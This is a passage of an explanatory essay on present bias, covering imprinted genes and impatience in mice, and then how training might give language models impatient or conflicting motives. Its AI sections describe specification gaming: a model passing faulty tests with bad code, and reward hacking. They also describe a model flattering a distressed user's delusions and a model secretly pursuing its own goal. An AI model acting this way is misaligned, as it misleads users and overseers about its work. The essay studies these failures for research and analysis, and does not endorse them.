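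| Gene in the boy | Chance that his half-sister shares it | Worth of eating now | Worth of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active only from the mother | 1/2 | 10 | 7 + 4 = 11 |
| Ordinary | 1/4 | 10 | 7 + 2 = 9 |
| Active only from the father | 0 | 10 | 7 |

Selection on genes that are active only when inherited from the mother favours waiting, while selection on the other genes favours eating now. Trivers similarly suggests that, in a choice between chocolate today and more chocolate tomorrow, genes involved in social life may favour saving benefits to share later, while genes involved in growth may favour eating the chocolate now.

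The conflict is smaller when most siblings share both parents. If one sibling in five has a different father, a gene from the father has a 40% chance of being in a sibling, against 50% for a gene from the mother. The two sets of genes then favour different choices about helping only when the benefit is between 2 and 2.5 times the cost. When the relatives who benefit are on the father's side, genes from the father favour helping more than genes from the mother do.

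### A maternal self and a paternal self

Haig's argument about the mind starts from the fact that some choices take effort. If a brain simply scored each option and picked the highest, no choice should feel like a struggle, except perhaps because the scores were hard to calculate. Spurrett reports that Haig offers three explanations, which can all be true. Some inner conflict may be only apparent. Some may come from limits on what selection could build, as when parts of a brain conflict without having opposed interests. And some may be real disagreement about ultimate ends, which imprinted genes could cause. In the Edge interview, Haig describes "different agents within the self" that have different measures of fitness.

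Trivers goes further and writes that we "literally have a paternal self and a maternal self". His example is a woman attracted to a cousin, the son of her mother's brother. A gene from her mother has a 1/2 chance of reaching her child through her, and the cousin may carry it too, which raises its expected number of copies in the child to 5/8. Genes from her father gain nothing from this choice. Both sets lose if inbreeding makes the child perhaps 5% less healthy. Trivers imagines the maternal genes urging her on while the paternal genes raise moral objections. He also suggests that one side might mislead the other, as people do, and calls this "selves-deception".

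Both men draw on experiments with mouse embryos that mixed normal cells with cells whose genes came only from mothers or only from fathers. The mother-only cells did well in the cortex but poorly in the hypothalamus, a region that helps control hunger and other drives. The father-only cells did the reverse. Haig tentatively links this to the old contrast between reason and passion, but says too little is known for anything beyond "wild speculations".

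There is firmer evidence that imprinted genes affect behaviour. Peg1 and Peg3, two genes that are active only when inherited from the father, make female mice take better care of their young. Trivers explains that female mice often live with their sisters, and are more closely related to their sisters' pups through their mother's genes than through their father's. Selection on genes inherited from the father should therefore favour females that put their own pups first. But this evidence concerns how mice treat their relatives, not whether they will wait for food.

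### Mice that wait less, and mice that wait longer

Two experiments tested impatience directly. Dent, Humby and colleagues studied Nesp, a gene active only when inherited from the mother, in *Impulsive choices in mice lacking imprinted Nesp55* (2016). In *Impulsive Choice in Mice Lacking Paternal Expression of Grb10 Suggests Intragenomic Conflict* (2018), they gave the same task to mice without a working paternal copy of Grb10. Only the father's copy of that gene is active in the brain.

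In the task, a thirsty mouse poked its nose into a central hole and then into one on the left or right. One side gave 25 microlitres of diluted condensed milk after one second. The other gave 50 microlitres, after one second in the first part of the session, eight in the second and sixteen in the third. Each part began with four trials that offered only one side at a time, so that the mouse could learn the current delay. The mouse then made eight free choices.

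| | Nesp | Grb10 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy active in the brain | Mother's | Father's |
| Mice tested | 11 without the gene, 7 controls | 23 in total |
| Effect of removing the gene | Chose the larger reward less often | Chose the larger reward more often |
| Share of the variation between mice linked to the gene | About 30% | About 25% |
| Choice of the larger reward with equal delays | About 90% in both groups | About 80% in both groups |

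The 30% figure is calculated from the published test statistic, and the other figure comes from Dent and colleagues. Both are rough and may well be too high, because small experiments that find a significant difference tend to overestimate it. In both experiments, removing the gene did not change how well mice could stop a movement they had already begun, so the effect seems specific to choices about rewards.

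The controls in the Nesp experiment were well chosen because they carried the same broken copy of the gene but inherited it from their fathers, whose copy is normally silent. In a comparison of only four mice per group, mice without working Nesp also had about a tenth of the normal activity in two genes that brain cells use to make and recycle serotonin, a chemical messenger that other research links to waiting.

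Nesp, which is active when inherited from the mother, normally makes mice more willing to wait, while Grb10, which is active when inherited from the father, makes them less willing. The directions of these effects match the food example. Many brain cells contain the products of both genes. Dent and colleagues call these findings the first direct evidence that conflict within the genome affects adult behaviour.

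The Grb10 result is ambiguous. Mice without the gene already chose the larger reward more often in the first part of the session, when both rewards came after one second, and the gap between the groups did not grow significantly as the delay increased. If the gene only made the discount curve steeper, the groups should have started out equal and then diverged. Dent and colleagues suggest that the normal mice had come to dislike the side where they often had to wait, and avoided it even when both rewards came equally soon. This fits the lack of a difference between the groups in sessions where both rewards always came after one second.

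Two genes are also a small sample. If Nesp and Grb10 affected patience for reasons unrelated to conflict, their effects would still have a 50% chance of being opposite. Neither gene stood out in Sanchez-Roige and colleagues' search for genetic variants linked to discounting. But that search also missed dopamine genes with a known role in impulsive behaviour, so it is only weak evidence that Nesp and Grb10 don't affect discounting.

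### Caution instead of kinship

The pattern could also have a cause that doesn't involve relatives. In the wild, a rival may take a delayed reward or a predator may arrive first, so a mouse that takes the smaller reward at once may be cautious. Dent, Rienecker and colleagues trained mice to cross a chamber for food, then added a synthetic fox scent to its floor (*Mice lacking paternal expression of imprinted Grb10 are risk‐takers*, 2020). Mice without paternal Grb10 set off about 85 seconds sooner than normal mice. The scent made both groups equally jumpy, and both worked equally hard for milk, so the mice without paternal Grb10 seem to have accepted more danger for the same food. But they were no keener than normal mice to explore new places.

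A theory by Wilkins and Bhattacharya predicts that genes in one body can favour different choices. Selection can favour a gene that lowers the average number of offspring if it also makes that number vary less. In most mammals, some males have many young and others have none, so reducing this variation matters more for genes inherited from fathers. Genes that are active only when inherited from the father should therefore promote caution, which includes taking food that is already available.

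Kinship could also explain a difference in caution. If young males leave home and females stay, a mouse's neighbours are mostly relatives on its mother's side. Food lost to a neighbour still helps to spread copies of the genes the mouse inherited from its mother, so those genes should evolve to allow more risk. Dent and colleagues propose comparing species to separate the two explanations. The effect should vary with which sex leaves home if kinship is the cause, but should be much the same in nearly all mammals if the cause is the difference in males' success.

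Not all imprinting fits the conflict theory, either. *Genomic imprinting and its effects on postnatal growth and adult metabolism* describes a rival theory in which imprinting helps mother and offspring work well together, and gives Grb10 as an example. An early study linked the loss of this gene's paternal copy to social dominance, but *Detailed analysis of paternal knockout Grb10 mice suggests effects on stability* points to less stable social behaviour instead.

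### Can the other genes suppress the conflict?

Fewer than one gene in a hundred is known to be imprinted. In the food example, selection on ordinary genes favours eating now, so a mutation in any of them that cancelled the effect of a gene that favours waiting would tend to spread. Such a mutation could arise in thousands of genes. Trivers expected the majority of genes to override the effects of mitochondrial DNA for the same reason.

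But a few genes can have large effects, as Igf2 does on birth size. Selection can cancel an effect only if a suitable mutation arises and does little other harm, and the imprinted gene may evolve a stronger effect in response. Trivers reports Haig's suggestion that genes with opposite imprints could instead evolve a compromise, which would reduce the waste, but this is still only a theoretical possibility.

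### From divided genes to a divided mind

Even if genes push patience in opposite directions, the animal need not feel torn. Spurrett points out that a newborn mouse has one size, although Igf2 and Igf2r push it in opposite directions. A baby could likewise have one tendency to cry, even if genes from its father raise that tendency and genes from its mother lower it. The result might not be the best one for the genome as a whole, but that doesn't make the baby inconsistent. Similarly, if one gene raises the discounting parameter k from 0.2 to 0.3 per day and another lowers it back to 0.2, the animal will choose exactly as it would without either gene.

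The result would be different if the two sets of genes shaped two separate valuations and the brain averaged them. Suppose one valuation keeps 95% of a reward's value for each day of delay and the other keeps 70%. On average, a reward of 15 in five days is then worth 7.1, so the animal takes 10 today. If both rewards are thirty days further off, the 10 is worth 1.07 and the 15 is worth 1.25, so the animal prefers to wait. Each valuation discounts exponentially, but the animal's preference reverses because the impatient valuation adds almost nothing to the average at long delays. The mouse experiments give no evidence of two such valuations, and the brain scans by Kable and Glimcher fit a single one.

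Spurrett doubts that imprinting could build rival agents in the brain, because it only changes how active a gene is. But he accepts that it could change the balance between systems that exist for other reasons, for instance by making the hypothalamus larger relative to the cortex. Conflict between genes might therefore help explain why selection has not weakened an approach reflex like the one that leads pigeons to peck even when pecking loses them food. The reflex could be stronger than is best for the animal as a whole but still benefit the genes from one parent.

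The mouse experiments cannot test this because the smaller reward was always one second away, so the mice never chose while both rewards were still far off. Letting the same mutants commit to the larger reward in advance, as Rachlin and Green did with pigeons, would show whether Nesp or Grb10 affects whether mice stick to their plans, as well as how patient they are.

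## Which of these causes operate when a neural network is trained?

A neural network has no parents or descendants, so some of the causes described so far cannot apply to it. But several of the evolutionary explanations need only a process that keeps whatever worked in past conditions, and training is such a process. Developers use it to set the network's parameters, the many adjustable numbers on which its behaviour depends.

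### How developers make a large model

Language models produce text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Developers usually make them in three stages:

1. **Prediction.** The network works through a huge amount of text, mostly written by people, and gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss, a number that measures its error, is high when it gave a low probability to the token that actually came next.
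2. **Examples and ratings.** The network learns from examples of good answers. People or other models also compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and its scores serve as rewards for the language model.
3. **Tasks.** The model attempts problems that a program can check, such as mathematics questions with known answers or code that must pass tests. Right answers earn a reward.

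All three stages use gradient-based training. The training program calculates how a tiny change to each parameter would affect the loss or the expected reward, then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that improves it. When the signal is a reward, the program makes the tokens in well-rewarded answers more likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that one final reward then has to supervise many tokens. If a correct answer of 2,000 tokens contains a pointless detour, training makes the detour more likely too, unless it appears just as often in wrong answers.

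### What selection and training act on

Natural selection works at two levels, as the machine-learning researcher Quintin Pope explained in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). Animals learn throughout their lives, but most of what they learn is lost when they die, and only a slight change in the mix of genes reaches the next generation. A brain that makes two adjustments a second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Developers instead train one large network and keep what it has learned.

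| | Natural selection | Gradient-based training |
|---|---|---|
| What each step changes | How common each gene variant is | The parameters of one network |
| Where changes come from | Random mutation | A calculation for each parameter |
| When feedback arrives | Over a whole life | After each batch of text or tasks |
| Who chooses the target | Nobody | The developers |

A genome can shape an adult's motives only by shaping how a brain grows and learns, in surroundings that vary. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, an essay on comparisons between evolution and AI, says that evolution produces a phenotype, a general pattern for a body and its behaviour, whereas training produces the actual network that people will use.

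Training can therefore remove a harmful habit much faster than natural selection can. If animals without a certain reflex have 1% more offspring than animals with it, and start as one in a thousand of the population, they need about 700 generations to become half of it. In a network, the parameters behind a similar habit start to change with the first batch of tasks in which the habit lowers the reward. So it is harder to explain a network's faults by a lack of time to remove them.

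Training also resembles selective breeding, according to *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, because developers choose the conditions and what to reward, much as people did when they bred dogs from wolves. But breeders have to wait for a useful variation to appear, while gradient-based training calculates a change for each parameter.

### Discount factors and deadlines

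The growth term in the growth-plus-mortality rule has no counterpart in training, since a network does not reproduce. The counterpart of mortality is the discount factor γ (gamma), which multiplies a reward's value once for every step of delay. At a γ of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its full value.

Tannira and Bettencourt note that researchers often read the discount factor γ as the chance that the interaction continues for another step, which makes 1 − γ a hazard rate. Under this reading, a constant γ means a known, constant hazard and exponential discounting. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* contrasts this with Sozou's model, in which the hazard is uncertain.

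Language models mostly lack even this plain impatience. Nearly all training programs for them set γ to 1, according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), so a correct answer earns the same reward whether it takes 100 tokens or 10,000. Developers often discourage long answers in other ways, such as a penalty for excess length or a cutoff beyond which any answer earns nothing. A cutoff resembles a certain death on a known date, because delay doesn't reduce the reward before that point and makes it worthless afterward.

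Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, tried a discount factor γ just below 1. The table uses an invented example to show the effect, giving the value of three ways a model can answer at three discount factors.

| Way of answering | Correct | Tokens | γ = 1 | γ = 0.9999 | γ = 0.998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 90% | 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
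| Medium | 90% | 500 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| Short | 60% | 100 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.49 |

Without discounting, training does not favour medium answers over long ones. Slight discounting favours medium answers, and heavier discounting, with a discount factor γ below about 0.999, favours short, less accurate ones. Ayoub and colleagues proved that when γ is close enough to 1, the best policy is as accurate as possible and, among equally accurate policies, reaches correct answers in the fewest steps. In their experiments on mathematics problems, discounting made answers much shorter without making them less accurate.

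This impatience is over tokens rather than days, so training a model to finish a proof quickly does not by itself give it a reason to prefer $100 today to $105 next week.

The end of the episode (one complete attempt at a task) probably matters more. Rewards in training depend on what happens before the episode ends, so a benefit that arrives a month later adds nothing to the reward unless the reward includes a forecast of it. Training doesn't penalise the model for producing later benefits either, so it leaves the model's behaviour towards them undetermined rather than teaching it to prefer the present.

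### Motives that fit the average task

Dasgupta and Maskin's blackbird could not tell how likely a bush was to ripen early, so selection gave it an urge suited to the average bush. A network can acquire motives in the same way. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay from December 2025, defines a "motivation" as a part of a network's computation that favours actions it predicts will lead to a particular result. This definition does not require feelings or long-term goals.

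Suppose a model trains on 100 programming tasks, five of which have faulty tests that reject correct programs. A motive to do what the user asked earns reward on 95 tasks, while a motive to pass the tests, whatever they check, earns reward on all 100. Both lead to the same behaviour on the 95 tasks with sound tests, so training favours the second. When a user later supplies a faulty test, the model may write a bad program that passes it.

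Researchers call this specification gaming. The 2026 survey describes a boat-racing game in which a program earned points for collecting items as well as for winning. The program repeatedly circled a small area to collect the same items and never finished the race. Programmers who notice such a fault can change the reward, which the bird's ancestors could not do.

Ratings could produce something closer to present bias. Raters judge an answer when they read it, so an answer that pleases now and harms later can score well. The essay on selective breeding gives the example of a model that agrees with a distressed user's delusions instead of gently questioning them. Raters who thought carefully about the user's future would reduce this bias, but they would have to predict consequences they never see.

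### Deployment as a changed environment

Pope argues that ancient and modern people resemble two separate training runs, because each person today learns motives afresh from rewards and experience in modern surroundings. Pope therefore objects to the apparent parallel in the mismatch argument, in which training corresponds to the ancestral past and deployment, the period in which people use the finished model, corresponds to modern life.

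The objection is sound, and it means that mismatch can be purer in a network than in people. A network's parameters normally stay fixed during deployment, so a motive it learned in training carries over unchanged, whereas children who grow up with refined food learn to like it by eating it. The network can still adjust in a limited way to the text of a conversation.

Developers can reduce mismatch by training models on tasks like those they will meet in deployment. They also test models before release and retrain the ones that behave badly, which the December 2025 essay treats as a further round of selection. Mismatch is therefore most likely when deployment includes something absent from training and testing, such as a project lasting weeks when every earlier task ended within hours.

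### Limits on size and depth

Livnat and Pippenger's result, that limited resources can make conflicting parts useful, does not depend on biology. A neural network has a fixed number of parameters, arranged in layers that it uses in order for each token. *Selection processes for subagents* suggests that a network could face the same problem as the animal that has to prepare both to fight and to flee, if a decisive fact becomes available only in a late layer, with too few layers left to work out a plan. The essay proposes a test in which a network receives the decisive fact only at its last layer, but reports no results.

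The same essay argues that training may be more likely to find several small circuits, each for one goal, than one large circuit for all of them, if the small circuits do nearly as well. A circuit is a part of the network that does one job. A small circuit fixes the values of fewer parameters, so many more settings of the whole network contain it than contain a large one.

The limit on depth is less restrictive for models that reason in text. The number of layers limits what such a model can work out for one token, but the model can write down an intermediate result and read it back, so it can spread a hard decision over thousands of tokens.

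### Stages that leave traces

Each training stage starts from the parameters left by the previous one, so a model has a layered history. Later stages can adjust the same parameters as earlier ones, so these layers are not separate parts, which is what MacLean believed the brain's layers to be. Earlier behaviour survives mostly where later training gave no reason to change it.

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that sometimes occurs. If a model would try a trick once in a million attempts, it has about a 1% chance of trying it at least once in 10,000. The December 2025 essay suggests that many current models finish training without learning some forms of cheating that would have earned reward, because they never tried them. Their behaviour stays closer to what they learned from human text.

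The first stage can also supply ideas that later rewards strengthen. In 2022, the researcher Alex Turner argued that networks were unlikely to make reward itself their main goal, partly because they would form other motives before they learned about reward. Turner has since withdrawn that part of the argument. A language model is trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so the idea of seeking reward can occur early and be strengthened.

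### One loss for every parameter

Conflict between genes has no clear counterpart in training. It depends on genes having unequal chances of being in an organism's relatives, and a network has no relatives. Each update adjusts all the network's parameters to improve the same objective.

The nearest equivalent is a reward that combines several aims. Developers want answers that are helpful, harmless, short and accurate, and the 2026 survey reports that they usually add up the scores for these aims with fixed weights. Suppose helpfulness has a weight of 0.7 and brevity 0.3. An extra paragraph that raises helpfulness by 2 points and lowers brevity by 3 changes the total by 1.4 − 0.9 = +0.5, so training favours the paragraph. The conflicting aims are combined into one total before any parameter changes, whereas Igf2 and Igf2r counteract each other inside the mouse.

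Each module in Dulberg and colleagues' simulated animal learned from its own reward. Developers could train language models this way, but they usually add the scores together. Conflict can still arise if different tasks reward different things, such as agreeing with the user in conversation and correcting errors in mathematics.

### Learning from impatient people

Training on human text is a possible cause of present bias that evolution lacks. To predict that text, a network must predict what impatient people write, including their excuses and broken plans.

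In Keren and Roelofsma's experiment, 82% of people chose the smaller sum, $50, when it was available now, and 37% chose it when both sums were half a year away. A network trained on thousands of answers like these would have its lowest loss when its probabilities matched these shares. On the questions where the $50 was available now, a probability of 82% for the $50 would give an average loss of 0.47. If the network ignored the difference in timing and used 37% for both questions, its loss on these would be 0.90. Training would therefore push the network towards the human preference reversal, although it had never waited for anything.

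Real training text contains more than people's answers to questionnaires. Much of what people write about their choices recommends patience, and economics books explain that preference reversals are a mistake. The network might therefore reproduce the bias in a story about a tired shopper and correct it in an essay on pensions. Training on ratings and tasks could weaken the imitation further, or strengthen it if raters like answers that sound human.

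### Many motives or one?

These causes could leave a network with several separate motives or with a single goal. Filan (2023) asked Pope in an interview whether advanced AI would ruthlessly optimise one thing or have a jumble of desires that depend on context. The answer matters for present bias because a single unchanging goal would not by itself lead a network to abandon a plan when a small reward is within reach, but a motive that becomes active only near the reward could.

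Pope and Turner expect the jumble. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a notice from CHAI, the research centre where Turner then worked, summarises their account of people. When a friend smiles, the brain's reward system responds and strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit. This creates a "shard", an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations. An overview called *Shard Theory* applies the idea to reinforcement learning in general. A shorter introduction, also called *Shard Theory*, suggests that shards may become complex enough to negotiate with one another, and that this might explain why people act against their better judgement.

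The theory's premise, that reward strengthens whatever computation led to it, describes reinforcement learning well, but it doesn't determine how broad those computations are. In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave theoretical reasons to expect broad ones. Storing separate rules for many tasks would take up a lot of a network's capacity, while a general procedure that searches for ways to reach an objective could be compact and also work on new tasks. They warned that the procedure's objective might differ from the one the developers intended.

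According to the December 2025 essay, the answer depends on the training tasks. Suppose a special motive for one kind of reward uses one unit of a network's capacity, and a general motive to find out what scores well and do it uses twenty. If developers use five kinds of reward, five special motives use less capacity than the general one. If they use a thousand, the general motive uses far less, and almost every task strengthens it, while only one task in a thousand strengthens each special motive. Special motives are faster, though, because the network can act on them without working out what scores well.

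So shard theory is most plausible when the set of rewards is narrow, and Hubinger's argument is most plausible when it is varied. But training stops before a model's behaviour is perfect, and habits from human text can survive in either case. A later post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that that model leaves out reflection. A system that reasons about its own motives might notice that two of them conflict and settle on an exchange rate between them, which we would not predict from selection on training behaviour alone.

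Evidence about current models supports neither side fully. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) describes their misbehaviour as still somewhat incoherent, but increasingly like a motive to do well in training and tests. Turner argues against a stronger claim, that models seek reward for its own sake. In Turner's view, what people call "reward hacking" is almost always specification gaming, in which the model completes the task in an unintended way and leaves the reward signal alone. Turner has proposed a test that could prove this wrong, in which a system must choose between more reward with the task undone and a finished task with no extra reward. A system that seeks reward should reliably take the reward. Turner predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce a system that takes the reward in more than 70% of varied cases and also tries to interfere with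 the signal, though Turner considers this more likely now than in 2022.

### How far does the comparison with evolution reach?

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares warn that we should not expect training to give AI systems the goals that developers reward, since evolution favoured people who had more descendants, yet people use contraception. Pope had already rejected arguments of this kind, on the grounds that a result of evolution is no evidence about AI if we know the mechanism that produced it and AI training lacks that mechanism. Pope compares evolution to a carmaker whose cars explode because it fits landmines as hubcaps, from which other carmakers can learn almost nothing.

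The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, called this quite a leap, because the same standard would rule out most arguments from past cases. A commenter on the same response replied that the carmaker example was meant to show that two situations can look alike but have entirely different causes. The disagreement is partly about how alike the causes are. A commenter on *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* accepts most of the biological corrections but still considers natural selection a reasonable analogy for a system that learns the wrong goal.

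*The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects on different grounds. It argues that researchers can now study trained networks directly, so reasoning from evolution is like estimating the casualties of a war already under way from the average of past wars. The essay accepts only that a process which selects for one thing can produce a system that pursues another. A reader points out in a comment that this conclusion doesn't depend on evolution. A low loss shows that a network did well in training but not how it did so, and its behavior in new conditions depends on how.

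Pope's standard is more useful when we apply it to one cause at a time. Fitting motives to the average case requires only repeated reward for results, which evolution and training share, so the blackbird is a fair guide to how a network's motives might misfire. Conflict between parents' genes requires relatives, which a network doesn't have, so we can't draw conclusions about networks from imprinted mice. A person's own learning may be a closer comparison to training than evolution is, as Pope and a commenter on the essay both suggest, because learning also adjusts one system step by step. Researchers could adapt Adams's test of habit in rats to check whether a heavily trained network keeps repeating an action after its instructions make the result worthless.

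## Do trained AI systems show present bias or conflicting motives?

For several years, researchers have given language models the same choices psychologists give people between a smaller reward sooner and a larger one later. The results conflict on whether models are impatient. The review *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models discounted the future more steeply than people. Newer measurements suggest that models are several times more patient.

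### Money now or money later

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had models choose between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 in 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that a model valued as much as $1,000 now. If a model values $2,000 in a year as much as $1,000 now, a year's delay halves the value of money to it. For OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024), a hyperbola fitted these values closely and an exponential curve fitted them badly. The hyperbola also fitted larger models better than smaller ones.

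Mazeika and colleagues left out models whose answers gave no consistent curve, so the result covers only those with a fairly stable preference. It also doesn't establish present bias. Every choice included an option to take money now, so the experiment couldn't detect a preference reversal. The models answered with a single letter, so they couldn't work out compound interest in writing, and Enke and colleagues found that in people, errors in that arithmetic alone can produce a hyperbola.

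Mazeika and colleagues concluded that larger models give the future considerable weight, but the shape of a discount curve doesn't establish that. Under a hyperbolic curve with a k of 1 per month, $1,000 in five years is worth $16 today, compared with $547 under an exponential curve that falls 1% a month.

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) used a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between money today and more money later. They estimated k from the answers and compared it with published figures for people. The last column of the table shows what each k implies.

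| Who answered | k per day | Value today of $100 in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, Gemini and Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | $95 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | $93 |
| Qwen3-4B, playing a heroin user | 0.0041 | $89 |
| People in a control group | 0.013 | $72 |
| Heroin patients | 0.025 | $57 |

Psychologists have used this questionnaire for decades, so the models may have learned from published work what a patient set of answers looks like. Rios-Sialer and colleagues therefore also varied the amounts. They kept each smaller sum and its delay, and searched for the later sum at which the model switched, up to twenty times the smaller one. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, switched on 26 of the 27 questions. Its median k was 0.018, seven times the estimate from the original questionnaire and a little above the human figure. On one question k reached 0.657. Qwen3-8B, about twice the size, switched on only 8.

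Qwen3-4B did worse when it wrote out its reasoning first. It switched on only 10 questions, and once took $31 today over $620 in a week, writing that money today "can be useful for immediate needs or opportunities". Qwen3-8B, playing a heroin user, chose to wait 117 days for $54 when it could have had the same amount immediately, and wrote that the delay might help with impulse control. These explanations read like financial advice and addiction-recovery literature applied where they make no sense, which suggests that the networks were copying from text and were too limited to detect the mistake.

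### Do stronger models give steadier answers?

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also gave 30 models 960 prompts each, with a choice between $20,000 in six months and $100,000 to $500,000 in ten years. Most prompts included a deadline. When the deadline was one, two or five years away, only the $20,000 would arrive in time. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 chose the $20,000 every time in these cases, while Qwen3-4B chose it 24% of the time. A later version of Qwen3-4B chose it half of the time, because that model nearly always picked whichever option came first.

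When the prompt had no deadline, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in 92% of cases after the researchers swapped the order of the options. With a deadline 50 years away, GPT-5.4 did so in only 73%. So the stronger models are steadier, though not fully stable. Neither sum was available immediately, so the test is evidence about reasoning with deadlines and shows very little about present bias.

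Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found a similar pattern in choices about risk. The twelve models they tested ranked investments consistently, but moving an option within the list, or adding a third option that was clearly worse, changed how strongly a model preferred one investment to another. These changes matter mainly when a model is close to indifferent, so estimates of discount rates are especially vulnerable, because researchers derive them from the point of indifference.

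### Waiting as an agent

A model's questionnaire answers may differ from its behavior. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison that found substantial differences between the preferences models state and those their choices reveal. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), preferences inferred from choices described models' later actions substantially better than stated preferences did.

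*Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, on a version of Mischel's marshmallow test. At each of about twenty simulated minutes, the model wrote either that it would wait or that it ate the marshmallow. Eating earned 1 point and ended the run, and waiting to the end earned 2. The model waited to the end in 75.9% of 19,200 runs.

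In most runs, the prompt gave the model a character to play. Playing a child instead of an adult multiplied the odds of eating in any given minute by about 66, and characters who craved sweets ate sooner than those who merely liked them. When Manakina and colleagues removed both the age and the craving, the model waited until the end in nearly every run. The early eating therefore looks mostly like imitation of impatient people. Requiring the model to ask itself a question each minute raised the odds of eating by 42%, although the researchers had expected it to help the model wait.

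In about half of the runs that ended early, the model ate at the first decision, which is impatience rather than a broken plan. In the other half, it waited at least once before eating. That is closer to present bias, but nobody had asked the model beforehand whether it planned to wait. Waiting was also easier for the model than for a child, because a simulated minute is only another line of text.

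*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in a simulated job search, where the model accepts a wage offer or waits for a better one. An impatient searcher settles for less, so the offers a model accepts imply how heavily it discounts future pay. But the models' choices often didn't fit any consistent preference, and instructions meant to change their preferences worked less reliably than in simpler games about dividing money.

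### Agents with a built-in hyperbola

In some systems we know exactly where hyperbolic discounting comes from, because the designers put it there. William Fedus and colleagues did this in 2019, in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*. Their reinforcement learner estimated future reward with many discount factors γ at once, instead of one, and combined the estimates. The average of all exponential curves with γ between 0 and 1, each with equal weight, is a hyperbola with a k of 1 per step:

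∫₀¹ γᵗ dγ = 1/(1 + t)

This is Sozou's calculation in another form, with each γ standing for one possible hazard rate. A real agent can learn only a limited number of curves. With ten evenly spaced values of γ, from 0.05 to 0.95, a reward ten steps away keeps 8.7% of its value, close to the exact 9.1%. At fifty steps it keeps 0.8% instead of 2.0%, so the agent needs more values of γ close to 1 to handle long delays.

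Unlike Sozou's animal, such an agent can break its plans, because it applies the same average at every step and learns nothing from the steps that pass safely.

*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows this work and also cites brain studies, including one that found that dopamine signals in different parts of the striatum follow different time horizons. Language models mostly train without any discounting of reward, so hyperbolic discounting in their answers needs another explanation.

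### Do inconsistent errors reveal competing motives?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models that fail do so the same way each time. They generally gave a model each task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from that average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. A model that always makes the same mistake scores 0, and one whose errors are all inconsistent scores 1.

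The table works this out for three invented models answering a multiple-choice question, using squared differences, one of several versions that the researchers tried.

| Answers in ten attempts | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same wrong answer every time | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |
| Right six times, the same wrong answer four times | 0.32 | 0.48 | 60% |
| Right six times, two different wrong answers twice each | 0.24 | 0.56 | 70% |

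Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence was higher on questions that took more reasoning. When they split a model's answers to the same science question by length, the longer half was also more incoherent, though about as accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but about as incoherent or more so on the hardest ones. Averaging several answers reduced the variance, as we would expect of random error.

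The blogger RobertM objected in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that a model with tiny errors can score as highly incoherent. The table's arithmetic confirms this. If a model's wrong answers are always the same, its error-incoherence equals the share of answers it gets right, so a model that is right 99% of the time scores 99%. RobertM also thought that most of the results on model size showed incoherence staying the same or falling. In a comment, one of the researchers agreed that "coherence" was confusing and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. Another commenter noted that a player who bluffs at random because that is the best strategy would count as incoherent.

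*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the effect of length. A long argument can make more answer options look plausible than a short one can, whichever model is answering. In the table, spreading the wrong answers over two options raises the score from 60% to 70% without changing accuracy.

These results don't measure motives. A model with no motives that guesses will score high. A model with two opposed motives and a fixed exchange rate between them will give the same answer every time and score 0. A person who plans to save every month but always spends the money also fails consistently, so the measure would count her present bias as statistical bias. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, made a related point about deception. A model that secretly pursued its own goal would keep producing the same unwanted outcome, which would also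 appear as statistical bias.

Competing motives can cause inconsistency, as in the pigeons that pecked away their grain on some trials and held back on others, but inconsistency can also have other causes. The post *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* separates models that lose track of information during a long task, models that fail to look for information they need, and models whose values are faulty or in conflict. It proposes repeating the key information just before the decision and giving the model a way to ask for more. Only failures that persist after both changes would suggest a problem with values. The post predicts that few will, but it reports no test.

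### Telling the causes apart

A bias in a model's answers could come from human text, from the reward used in later training, or from the network's limits.

| Cause | What we should see | A test |
|---|---|---|
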